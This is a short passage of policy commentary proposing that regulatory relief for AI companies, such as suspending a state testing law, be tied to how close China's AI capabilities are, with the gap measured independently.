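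Officials can also attach conditions to what they grant because of the race. If a company wants relief from a rule because China is close behind, Congress could grant it only while China stays close. For example, it might suspend a state testing law only while the measured gap is under six months and China has not verifiably accepted similar limits. On the late-2026 estimates of six to nine months, the testing law would already apply. Setting the threshold would force legislators to answer Qian's question about how large a lead is large enough. It would also give companies a reason to make the American lead look small, so someone other than the companies would have to measure it.
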